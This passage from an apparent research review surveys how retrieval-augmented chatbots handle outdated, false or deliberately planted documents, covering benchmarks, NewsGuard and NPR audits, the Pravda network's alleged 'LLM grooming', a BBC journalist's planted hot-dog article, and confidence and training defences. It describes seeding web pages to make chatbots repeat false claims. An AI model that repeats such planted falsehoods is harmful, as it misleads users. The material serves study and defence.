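*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied outdated pages by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024. When a sentence had changed, a small model checked whether the fact had changed or only the wording. Language models then wrote a question with a current answer and an outdated one. The benchmark has 96,124 questions, and the main tests used 10,000 of them.

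The prompt included the current date, the date each passage was last changed, and an instruction to prefer the newest information. In both conditions below, the model received three passages, one of which contained the current answer. In the first condition, the other two were on a similar subject but didn't contain the answer. In the second, an outdated passage replaced one of those two.

| Model | Right, no outdated passage | Right, one outdated | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated |
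|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 81.1% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 4.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 54.5% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

The remaining answers were uncertain. Adding one outdated passage at least tripled the rate of wrong answers, even though the dates showed which passage was newer. The order of the passages also affected accuracy, in opposite directions for different models. With just the current passage and the outdated one, Llama 70B was right 90.1% of the time when the current one came first and 75.1% when it came last. Qwen was right 42.1% of the time with the current passage first and 70.0% with it last.

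The models often gave a confident wrong answer when retrieval found only an outdated passage, but mostly expressed uncertainty when it found neither the outdated passage nor the current one.

Removing the old pages at the search stage is difficult too. The team built a search engine that held both old and current versions of each article. An outdated version appeared in the top five results for 88% of questions, and a current one for 87%. When the team ranked older pages lower, outdated versions appeared in the top five for 50% of questions, but current versions appeared for only 70%.

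### What makes a page convincing to a model

Many contested questions have no agreed answer, so a test can only measure which page a model sides with. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and collected real web passages on both sides. A model read one passage from each side, in both orders, and had to answer from the text alone. A passage's win rate is

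win rate = (pairings in which the model gave the passage's answer) ÷ (all its pairings with opposing passages)

For Llama 2, the test had 238 questions and 2,208 passages, and the researchers rated only passages that had met at least five opponents.

Passages more similar to the question won more often for four of the five models, all except GPT-4. Readability had no clear effect. The researchers then used another model to edit the passages. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective left the win rate unchanged or lowered it, compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. But adding a first line that stated the text was about the question, and then repeated the question, raised the win rate substantially.

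This may help explain why the false review in *DRNOISE*, which repeated both conditions in the question, worked so well. But the models date from 2023 and received no web addresses or publication dates, so they had little basis for preferring a good source. A current search agent can usually see at least the site's name.

### Audits of public chatbots

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims from its own database. Its August 2025 test used ten claims, with three prompts for each (Dataconomy, 2025). One prompt was a neutral question, one was worded as if the claim were true, and one was written to get around the chatbot's safety rules. About one response in three contained false information.

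The results for individual products are imprecise. The Decoder lists error rates of 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini, which would be three and five answers out of 30. With so few answers, a 95% confidence interval for Claude's rate runs from about 2% to 27%, so the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

Perplexity had debunked every claim in August 2024, but a year later it repeated false claims almost half the time. Over that year, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), developers gave their chatbots web access and had them decline fewer prompts. These changes made the chatbots more useful for some questions but also more likely to repeat falsehoods. When Euronews (2025) asked the companies about the results, none replied immediately. Mistral, which repeated false claims 37% of the time in both years, had linked an earlier set of errors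 to differences between its assistants with web search and those without.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026. The company repeated the audit in May, but its public page for that edition doesn't give a rate.

Some of these failures have little to do with documents, since a chatbot can follow a malicious prompt without having been misled. When Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, asked voice assistants to produce false claims as audio, ChatGPT complied 45% of the time and Gemini 50%. A refusal can also count as a failure. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk 53% of pro-China falsehoods, compared with 24% for Western ones, mainly because the Chinese ones often declined to answer.

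NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with ordinary search and avoided malicious prompts. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access in July 2026. The chatbots fully debunked the narrative about three-quarters of the time. For example, every chatbot rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had actually shelled.

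The chatbots left a false narrative unchallenged less often than search engines did. NPR counted a search engine as leaving a narrative unchallenged when the only relevant links on its first page of results repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links. Google disputed the method, saying that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and that the questions were rare in normal use. Microsoft replied that its answers were based on search results. The failed queries that NPR had shared with Microsoft no longer produced a summary. Anthropic and Meta described their existing safeguards, while SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did not respond.

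### Deliberate seeding or missing pages

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites an estimate that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. According to Meduza (2025), NewsGuard concluded that the network publishes these claims to influence chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

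Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, offer a different explanation based on data voids, their term for gaps in coverage of a question. From Manchester and Bern, they tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. According to a University of Technology Sydney page (UTS, 2025), 5% of responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. Riddle, a publication about Russia, reports that chatbots drew on such sites more often when a question had received little coverage elsewhere. An appendix to the study, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), shows that a NewsGuard question about whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social produced no references to the Pravda network.

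The 33% and the 5% aren't directly comparable. According to the Al Jazeera opinion piece *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?*, NewsGuard didn't release its prompts, wrote two-thirds of them to provoke or assume a falsehood, and counted cautious answers as disinformation. The last two choices would each raise NewsGuard's rate.

The two explanations are also compatible, because a propagandist can publish pages for chatbots to find and succeed mainly where nobody else has written about the subject. Lawfare argues that state-backed outlets often aim to influence AI models, but the chatbots' answers aren't enough to establish what the publishers intended. The falsehoods can also reach a model indirectly through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found links to the network among Wikipedia's sources.

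Testing the same claim twice gives better evidence for the data-void explanation. In October 2026, a video, probably altered with AI, contained a baseless accusation against a candidate in Texas. UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors* describes a NewsGuard test in which Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot repeated the accusation. After fact-checkers widely debunked the video, the same tools cited the fact-checkers. Microsoft said reliable information had been scarce at first. A published correction isn't always enough, though. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it wrote about them.

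In February 2026 BBC reporter Thomas Germain showed how easily one person can fill a data void. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, he describes spending 20 minutes writing an article for his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited a championship he had invented. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within a day, but Claude wasn't.

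This case resembles the two-worlds argument, because no other page could contradict him. Claude's answer shows that a model can still doubt an implausible claim. But one joke isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, and few users would have come across it. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's data show almost no searches for the topic.

### Why audits don't give the everyday error rate

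Suppose a share w of users' questions concerns a falsehood in circulation. A chatbot gets a share a of those questions wrong and a share b of all others. Then

everyday error rate = wa + (1 − w)b

An audit such as NewsGuard's estimates how often a system gets questions about falsehoods wrong, and only for the claims and wording the audit chose. If 1% of everyday questions are about falsehoods, and the error rate is 28% on those and 5% on the rest, the everyday error rate is about 5.2%. Questions about falsehoods contribute only 0.3 percentage points of that. Their true share of everyday questions is unknown. The audits could also miss most everyday errors, because a database of viral falsehoods is unlikely to include an old benefit rate or a wrong registration deadline.

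Tests with ordinary questions come closer to measuring b. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports an October 2026 study of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), which used real voter questions. Outdated or inaccurate information appeared in 13.9% of answers about how to vote. Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have missed the chance to register. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards might have been inactive because the researchers partly used its programming interface instead of the website. IFPG said it had compared the two and found similar results. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

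The table compares this study with the others. The startup Forum AI tested eight chatbots on election questions, and its figure comes from UA.News.

| Test | Questions | Counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Ten false claims in the news | Repeating the claim | Over 28% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 30 on state propaganda | Anything short of a full debunking | About 25% |
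| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 on Kremlin-linked claims | Repeating disinformation | 5% |
| IFPG, October 2026 | Authentic voter questions | A clear factual error | 5.1% |
| Forum AI, 2026 | Election questions | At least one factual error | Nearly 40% |

The last two rows differ by a factor of almost eight, although both concern elections. The chatbots and questions differed, but the scoring probably matters too, since a long answer is more likely to contain at least one small error.

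These rates also don't show how many errors came from bad documents. Full Fact asked five models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report. The models were usually right and resisted well-known misinformation. But DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister on 15 September, weeks after Andy Burnham had replaced him, and that answer could have come from its memory or from an old page. Gemini had an accurate source but miscounted migrants arriving by small boat between January and June, because it subtracted July's arrivals from a total that ran to 1 August. NPR cites a study in which the cited pages failed to support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews.

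### How often retrieved pages are wrong

Nobody seems to have taken a random sample of users' questions and checked every page that a chatbot retrieved. The study of conflicting search results does allow a rough lower bound for factual questions. A quarter of the questions had conflicting results, with 2.47 answers on average. Only one answer can be right, so at least 1.47 were wrong, and each wrong answer came from at least one of up to ten results:

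0.25 × 1.47 ÷ 10 ≈ 3.7%

If the annotators were right, at least one result in 27 therefore supported a wrong answer. The true share could be much higher, because several results may give the same wrong answer, and results that all agree may all be wrong. The annotators' judgements are also uncertain. When one of the researchers checked 50 questions, agreement on whether a conflict existed was 0.615, where 1 is perfect agreement.

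RAGuard reports much higher figures for political claims. Similarity search returned a misleading post for 21.3% of claims when it fetched one post, and for 44.8% when it fetched five. Only 29.8% of claims have a post labelled as misleading for that claim, so the 44.8% must either include posts labelled for other claims or cover only some of the claims.

Knowing how often retrieved documents are misleading wouldn't be enough to tell whether retrieval is worthwhile, because that also depends on how often the other documents help. On RECALL, the break-even point for Llama2, where the harm from false paragraphs cancels the benefit of true ones, was 27% or 41% false paragraphs, depending on the dataset, but every true paragraph in RECALL contained the answer. In RAGuard, only 11.1% of the posts were misleading, yet retrieval still lowered accuracy, partly because few posts were helpful.

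### Real and planted documents compared

Real falsehoods often mislead models less than planted ones because other people have already rebutted them. In *DRNOISE*, agents usually switched to the planted answer, whereas chatbots in the NPR test failed on about a quarter of the questions about state propaganda. NewsGuard had written a fact-check for each of those propaganda narratives, while the correct answers in *DRNOISE* were scattered across several records. Models lack that help when a rumour is new or its subject is obscure, as with the Texas video and the hot-dog article.

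But real documents can also be more misleading than invented ones. In *Task Matters*, GPT-5.2 resisted absurd invented passages better than real ones. Outdated pages are especially convincing because they were once correct and contain no sign of an edit. Two studies tested Llama 3.1 8B with three passages, one of them bad. Yigit-Sert's machine-written falsehoods increased the share of right answers it lost by only 6 points, while an outdated Wikipedia passage in *HoH* lowered its accuracy by 23. The model's own knowledge probably explains part of this difference. Yigit-Sert counted only questions the model had answered correctly without documents, whereas the *HoH* questions concern facts that changed in 2024, probably after its training data ended.

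## Using the model's confidence to choose between memory and document

If a model's confidence perfectly separated its correct answers from its wrong ones, the model could keep its own answer when confidence was high and follow the document otherwise. With one document and two possible answers, the Bayes calculation favors the document only if the document's reliability exceeds the model's confidence in its own answer. PopQA's popularity rule was an early attempt to make this choice, using page views as a proxy for the model's knowledge. Later methods use the model's own confidence, so they work only as well as that confidence separates true memories from false ones.

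### How models respond to graded errors

The ClashEval benchmark, the source of the Rybovalov question, tests whether a model's confidence affects what it does with a document. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 1,278 questions from web pages: 249 on drug doses, 238 on news, 191 on Olympic records, and 200 each on dates, names and places. Each question comes with the passage that answers it and with edited copies that make the answer wrong by a controlled amount. They multiplied most numbers by each of ten factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to 100 years in steps of 20. They changed names and places at three levels, so "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

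Six models answered with and without the passages. The table covers cases where either the model's own answer or the document was right, but not both. In the remaining cases the model gave a third answer.

| Model | Only memory right: kept memory | Only memory right: followed document | Only document right: followed document | Only document right: kept memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
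| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% | 4.1% |

Claude Opus followed false documents about half as often as GPT-4o but accepted true ones just as often, so its resistance didn't come from a general tendency to reject documents.

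Models were less likely to adopt a document's value when it was far from their own answer. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg, while the true figure was 30 mg. It still answered 20 mg when given passages edited to say 3 mg or 300 mg, but it changed its answer to 45 mg when the passage gave that dose, which is a 50% overdose.

The models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answers. For the three models whose token probabilities were available, Wu and colleagues measured confidence by the average log probability of the tokens in the closed-book answer (the one given without the document). The steepest trend had a slope of −0.45, so a 10-point rise in the answer's probability went with a 4.5-point fall in the chance of following the document. Even on that trend, going from zero to full confidence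 lowers the chance by only 45 points, whereas the Bayes rule calls for switching entirely from the document to memory at a threshold.

(Some of the reference answers are doubtful. One of the paper's examples gives 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating, which would require an average speed of over 700 kilometres an hour.)

### The token-probability correction

Wu and colleagues turned the second finding into a simple algorithm:

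1. Ask the question without the document, and record the answer and its mean token probability.
2. Ask it again with the document, and record the same two things.
3. Return the closed-book answer if its probability is higher. Otherwise return the answer given with the document.

This comparison favours the document, because answers given with a passage tend to have very high probabilities. A calibrated version therefore compares each answer's percentile within its own group. If a closed-book answer with a probability of 0.7 ranks in the top quarter of closed-book answers, and a document-based answer at 0.9 ranks in the bottom half of document-based answers, the calibrated version chooses the closed-book answer.

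The published error rates are consistent with a sample in which only the model's memory was right in half the cases and only the document was right in the other half. Doubling the published rates gives the error rate within each half, shown here for GPT-4o.

| | Accuracy | Only memory right: followed document | Only document right: kept memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.5% | 60.8% | 4.1% |
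| Raw probabilities | 69.3% | 38.8% | 8.6% |
| Percentiles | 75.4% | 21.4% | 17.0% |

The model's confidence is clearly informative. Randomly replacing answers with closed-book ones, until the same number of true documents had been overridden, gave an accuracy of only 57.5%. But the percentile version also made GPT-4o about four times as likely to reject a true correction, and it raised Llama-3's rate from about 4% to 38%.

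Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the document is the one in the right. For GPT-4o, the percentile version added about 40 points of accuracy where only memory was right and cost about 12 where only the document was. If d is the share of these conflicts in which the document is right, the gain and the loss cancel when

40(1 − d) = 12d, so d ≈ 77%

Above that share, the correction makes the system worse. A company with a well-kept document store could easily be above it.

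The method also departs from the Bayes rule because its second probability measures how predictable the answer is once the passage is in the prompt, not how reliable the source is. A clearly written false passage can make its answer as predictable as a clearly written true one can.

### Asking the model to weigh both sides

Huang and colleagues use the term "situated faithfulness" for the ability to answer correctly whether the context is true or false. They compared two ways of achieving it. In rule-based methods, a program extracts a confidence score and applies a fixed rule. The most successful rule keeps the closed-book answer if its probability exceeds 0.5 and otherwise uses the document's answer.

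In self-guided methods, the model makes the choice. The implicit version warns it that the context may be wrong, places the context after the question and asks for an answer. The explicit version has more steps:

1. The model answers from memory.
2. In response to a separate prompt, it answers from the document.
3. It writes out the facts behind its own answer and how sure it is of them.
4. It checks the document against those facts and chooses one of the two answers.

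Across six question sets, each with a true and a false context for every question, GPT-4o averaged 53.9% when it simply read the context and about 78% with the self-guided approach, a gain of 24.2 points. However, half the contexts were false by design, and GPT-4o would have scored 70.8% by ignoring them all, so the more relevant gain is about 7 points. For GPT-4o mini, the explicit version reached 69.5%, compared with 51.7% for reading the context and 59.0% for memory alone.

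Llama-3-8B did better with the fixed threshold (58.7%) than with explicit reasoning (53.5%). In one case, it had to name the city where Richard Daley was mayor for 21 years. Its reasoning correctly listed him as mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, which is 21 years and enough to answer the question. It still chose Philadelphia because the false document supported that answer and the model had no information about his serving as mayor elsewhere.

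The researchers improved this reasoning with training. For each question, they told the model truthfully which answer was right and had it write an argument, then told it the opposite and had it write another. They then trained the model to make the first kind of argument more likely than the second. This raised Llama's score to 62.4%, and the trained model chose Chicago. Arguments written by GPT-4o worked less well on most question sets, probably because they relied on facts that Llama didn't have.

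A later test found less consistent benefits. Jin and colleagues told Qwen2.5-14B to put the correct answer first and be sceptical of the context. Its accuracy still fell from 91.5% without passages to 42.0% with misleading ones on one question set, and from 92.8% to 36.0% on another. They also tried the methods of Huang and colleagues. Some recovered more correct answers but substantially reduced accuracy on questions that depended on the context, while others preserved that accuracy but still resisted false passages poorly.

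### Treating memory as another document

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, had the model write its memory down so that it could compare it with the search results passage by passage. Their method has three steps:

1. The model writes a short passage from memory, or none if it has nothing reliable to add.
2. It receives this passage with the retrieved ones, each labelled by source. It groups passages that agree, identifies conflicts between groups and discards irrelevant text.
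3. It proposes an answer for each group and picks the most reliable, considering the source, the amount of agreement and how thorough the information is.

For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet incorrectly named Zachary Levi from memory as the actor who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. One retrieved passage seemed to support this answer, but four others named Jason Lee, and the model's final answer was Lee.

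The main test used about 1,000 questions with ten Google passages each. On 19.2% of the questions, Claude's answer from memory conflicted with its ordinary RAG answer and one of the two was right. Memory was right in 47.4% of those conflicts, so ordinary RAG lost about 9 points of accuracy by overriding it (0.192 × 0.474). Astute RAG chose correctly in about 80% of the conflicts, compared with 52.6% for ordinary RAG, which should add about 5 points (0.192 × (0.80 − 0.526)). Overall accuracy rose from 55.5% to 61.7%. The extra point probably came from questions that neither memory nor the passages answered correctly alone, where Astute RAG also helped.

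| Model | Memory alone | Ordinary RAG | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.5% | 55.5% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.3% | 53.7% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-Large, 128B | 51.1% | 54.7% | 59.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo, 12B | 40.2% | 48.3% | 51.3% |

When Claude's memory and the documents conflicted, the documents were right only 52.6% of the time, far below the 77% at which GPT-4o's token-probability correction would stop helping. This is encouraging for confidence methods, since the passages came from real searches. However, about 70% of the passages lacked the right answer, so many of the failures may have come from irrelevant text instead of false claims. The "worst-case" test has the same limitation because it used only unhelpful passages. These lowered ordinary RAG more than 50 points below memory alone, while Astute RAG came close to memory alone. Neither test covers several well-written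 pages that repeat one falsehood, and Astute RAG's emphasis on agreement would seem to favour that falsehood.

### Learning when to search

A model can also use its confidence earlier, to decide whether to fetch documents. *Self-RAG* (2023) trains a model to insert special markers into its own text. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), these markers indicate whether to retrieve more passages, whether a passage is relevant, whether the model's statement follows from the passage, and whether the whole response is useful.

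A separate critic model first adds the markers to training examples, more than 150,000 according to *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026). The main model then learns to produce the markers like any other token. After training, it can retrieve up to ten passages, process them in parallel and use the markers to help choose between possible continuations.

The first marker acts as a learned boundary between what the model knows and what it needs to look up, and the third checks whether the answer is faithful to the passage. If the model reads the edited passage about Rybovalov and answers "Sevastopol", the answer is faithful because it follows from the passage. Self-RAG can therefore avoid a false document by not searching, but none of its four markers indicates whether a retrieved document is true.

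Newer methods use reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes Search-R1 as an early model that learned to search only when necessary. *AdaSearch* (2025) re-tested the published model and found that it searched on every question. Its training rewarded correct final answers, which gave little incentive to skip a search that might help. *AdaSearch* uses F1 to score how well a model's search decisions identify the questions it can answer from memory, and Search-R1 scored 0. A model trained without search scored higher but answered fewer questions correctly.

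*SAAS* (2026) determines during training which questions need a search. The current model attempts a question several times with search disabled and several times with it enabled. Comparing the two groups shows whether the question needed a search and how much searching was enough, and the reward discourages searching more than that. The comparison has to continue throughout training because the model may learn to answer questions from memory that it once had to look up. Fixing the boundary between the two kinds of question at the start gave worse results.

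*BAPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to abstention. It rewards "I don't know" only when the agent cannot answer the question, and has a second mechanism to stop the agent from getting the reward by giving up too easily. What an agent can answer depends on its planning and search results as well as its memory.

These rewards should reduce a model's exposure to false pages on subjects it knows, but they do not help with the questions it still searches for, where it has the least knowledge to judge what it finds.

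### When the evidence is insufficient

If neither source seems good enough, the model can abstain. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question, even an incorrect one. A model can judge this without knowing the right answer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

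Adding documents made the models less willing to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. But refusing whenever the context is insufficient would be too strict, because leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Joren and colleagues combined two signals instead:

1. The model estimates the probability that its answer is correct.
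2. A smaller model labels the context as sufficient or insufficient.
3. A logistic regression uses both to predict whether the answer is wrong.
4. The system abstains if the predicted risk is above a threshold, which the operator chooses.

When it helped, adding the sufficiency label to self-rated confidence raised the share of the model's answers that were correct by 2% to 10%, compared with using confidence alone. The label made no improvement for Google's Gemma 27B on one set of multi-step questions.

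By this definition, a single false document that answers the question is sufficient. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) told three small models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters to abstain if the context lacked enough information. They answered at most 1% of the questions when no passage contained the answer, but 41.6% when one of the five passages contained a planted wrong answer. Asking them to reason first about whether the context was sufficient lowered the latter figure only to 37.8%.

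Setiawan then added a check against the model's memory. The model answers a second time without documents and states its confidence from 0 to 100. If this confidence is below 50, or the model has no answer, the system keeps the document-based answer. If it is 50 or higher and the two answers differ, the system abstains. The share of misleading cases the system answered fell to 13.3%, but when the passages were good, the check also discarded half of the answers the model would have got right.

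The check was bad at telling misleading passages from good ones. It removed 68% of the answers to misleading passages and 58% of all answers to good ones, because the models' memory was poor. Without documents, they were right on only 12.0% of the questions used for the misleading test, and a confident wrong memory will usually disagree with both true and false passages. On one question set, the smallest model declined to answer from memory 95% of the time, so the check had almost no effect. Larger models with better memories might do much better, but Setiawan didn't test any.

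### Outdated facts and rare ones

Confidence rules should work worst when the model has high confidence in an outdated memory or low confidence in a correct memory of a rare fact. The question sets used by Huang and colleagues allow a rough comparison. TriviaQA mostly covers well-known facts, PopQA includes many obscure ones, and FreshQA includes facts that change. The table gives GPT-4o mini's accuracy with true contexts, then with false ones.

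| Method | TriviaQA | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 81.7% | 56.7% | 53.0% |
| Simply reading the context | 96.0%, 12.3% | 97.7%, 11.0% | 96.3%, 2.3% |
| Token-probability correction | 94.7%, 39.7% | 95.0%, 17.7% | 88.7%, 22.7% |
| Confidence threshold of 0.5 | 89.6%, 77.0% | 84.0%, 50.0% | 83.6%, 38.3% |
| Implicit self-guided | 96.3%, 48.0% | 97.0%, 48.3% | 93.7%, 26.3% |
| Explicit self-guided | 92.3%, 71.3% | 93.0%, 51.0% | 82.7%, 47.0% |

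When the contexts were true, explicit reasoning lowered scores by 4 to 5 points on TriviaQA and PopQA but by almost 14 on FreshQA. This is consistent with the concern about outdated memory, although FreshQA's questions also vary in how much reasoning they need.

The problem would remain even if the model had been perfectly calibrated when its training ended. Suppose it is 95% sure that Alex Chriss runs PayPal, and a page that is right 90% of the time names Enrique Lores. Under the rule, the model keeps Chriss because 0.95 is greater than 0.90. But if there is a 20% chance that PayPal has changed CEOs since training, the model's confidence should be only 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and it should follow the page. None of the rules above makes this adjustment. Models that learn when to search have a similar weakness. If a model is rewarded for not searching on questions its memory answered correctly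 during training, it may also be less likely to search after the fact has changed.

Rare facts have the opposite problem, because the model too often gives up a correct memory for a false document. On PopQA, GPT-4o mini knew 56.7% of the answers, but with false contexts the token-probability correction gave the right answer only 17.7% of the time. It preserved less than a third of what the model knew, compared with about half on TriviaQA. The threshold of 0.5 preserved about 88% on PopQA and 94% on TriviaQA. Raising the threshold makes the model follow more true documents but lose more rare memories. When the researchers tuned it for Llama-3-8B on PopQA, accuracy rose from 75% to 90% with true contexts and fell from 42% to 35% with false ones.

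No single confidence threshold can solve both problems, because outdated answers require a higher threshold and rare facts require a lower one. A system would have to identify which kind of fact it was handling.

### How far to trust the confidence

The models in ClashEval were mostly overconfident. The table compares the mean probability of their closed-book answers with the share that were right.

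| Domain | GPT-4o: probability | GPT-4o: right | Llama-3: probability | Llama-3: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 81.8% | 57.8% | 79.3% | 31.7% |
| Places | 87.7% | 57.5% | 85.3% | 29.0% |
| Names | 84.7% | 44.5% | 77.0% | 16.5% |
| News | 46.9% | 8.8% | 60.8% | 7.1% |
| Olympic records | 49.8% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 37.7% |
| Dates | 77.3% | 54.0% | 72.0% | 16.0% |

GPT-4o was much less confident about news than about most other subjects, which is useful, but its 47% confidence was still far too high for answers that were right 9% of the time. It was also underconfident about Olympic records, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score wouldn't work. Part of the mismatch comes from measuring confidence as an average over tokens, which can be high for a wrong name if the rest of the name is easy to predict after its first few letters.

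Better calibration doesn't guarantee better choices. Huang and colleagues point out that a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. When they recalibrated Llama-3-8B's scores, its accuracy on TriviaQA fell by about 2 points.

There is less evidence on current models. Among answers to the revised AA-Omniscience questions that were clearly right or wrong, about three quarters of Claude Fable 5.1's were right, compared with about 92% of Gemini 4 Carbon's. Carbon's decision to answer instead of abstaining is therefore a much better sign of accuracy than Fable's. However, the test doesn't give models any documents, so it doesn't measure how they choose between memory and a document.

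Documents can also distort the confidence a system is trying to measure. *NOVA* (2026) gave two 8-billion-parameter models the correct passage, either alone or with others. Adding a counterfactual passage made calibration much worse, yet the models' average stated confidence stayed about the same. Even irrelevant passages made them more confident. Yigit-Sert likewise found that wrong answers became noticeably more assertive when only one of three passages was false. In RECALL, by contrast, token probabilities fell when false text misled ChatGLM2, so they may reflect a conflict that the model's stated confidence does not.

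The token-probability correction and the 0.5 threshold both measure confidence in memory before the model reads anything, which is therefore safer. The document's reliability still needs a separate estimate, and models seem worse at judging it than at judging their own memory. With GPT-4o mini, thresholds on confidence in memory gave 66.9% accuracy across the six question sets, while thresholds on confidence in the document gave 53.2%, hardly better than simply reading the document.

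## Training models and filtering documents

Confidence rules leave the model and the retrieved documents unchanged. A developer can also train the model to cope with bad documents, or can remove suspect documents or give them less weight before the model answers.

### Learning from bad documents

*Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* introduced a simple training method called RetRobust in 2023. The researchers took questions with known answers and put one passage before each. With equal probability, this was the top Google result, a low-ranked result or a passage retrieved for a different question. They then trained Llama-2-13B to give the right answer whichever passage it received, using the standard loss:

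loss = −log P(right answer | passage, question)

The loss is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability, so the model learns to use a helpful passage and ignore an unhelpful one. About 1,000 questions were enough to teach it this. On Natural Questions, the trained model scored 45.7% with the top Google result, while the much larger Llama-2-70B scored at most 42.4% without this training. Random passages lowered an untrained model's scores by more than 10 points on average across five question sets. Given random passages, the RetRobust model did about as well as a model trained and tested without any passages.

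RetRobust's bad passages were irrelevant or unhelpful, but not deliberately falsified. *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (Fang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) added false ones. Its method, RAAT, uses four versions of each training question. One has only a passage containing the right answer. The other three each add a second passage, which is off-topic in one version, on-topic but without the answer in another, and false in the third. To make the false passage, the researchers took another passage containing the right answer and replaced the answer with a wrong one.

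At each step, RAAT calculates the loss on all four versions and trains mainly on the hardest:

L = L_max + 0.1 × (L_max − L_min)²

If the four losses are 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, then L = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.949. The second term discourages the model from doing well on one version at the expense of another. The model also learns to identify which of the four versions it has received.

The table shows exact-match accuracy for Llama-2-7B on 3,000 questions from three datasets. The true passage was always present.

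| Training | True passage only | Irrelevant passage added | False passage added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8% | 42.9% | 38.4% |
| True passages only | 74.0% | 72.7% | 65.4% |
| RetRobust | 73.8% | 73.0% | 68.4% |
| All four versions equally | 80.2% | 81.2% | 79.2% |
| RAAT | 83.1% | 82.7% | 82.1% |

Adding a false passage lowered the RetRobust model's score by 5.4 points and the RAAT model's by only 1. Training on irrelevant passages therefore helped only a little with false ones. Most of RAAT's advantage came from including all four versions in training, which also gave the model more examples. Concentrating on the hardest version added about 3 points.

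The score in the last row is suspiciously high. The prompt contains two passages with different answers, and a model of this size can't have memorised 80% of the answers. Without passages, the trained Llama-2-13B in the RetRobust study scored only 34.1% on Natural Questions. RAAT probably learned to spot signs of the editing, such as a name that doesn't fit the rest of its passage. Fang and colleagues found that after training, the model's internal representations of prompts with false passages formed a cluster far from the others, which is consistent with this explanation. A false passage written from scratch might not contain such signs. The test also always included a true passage alongside the false one.

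### Changing selected neurons

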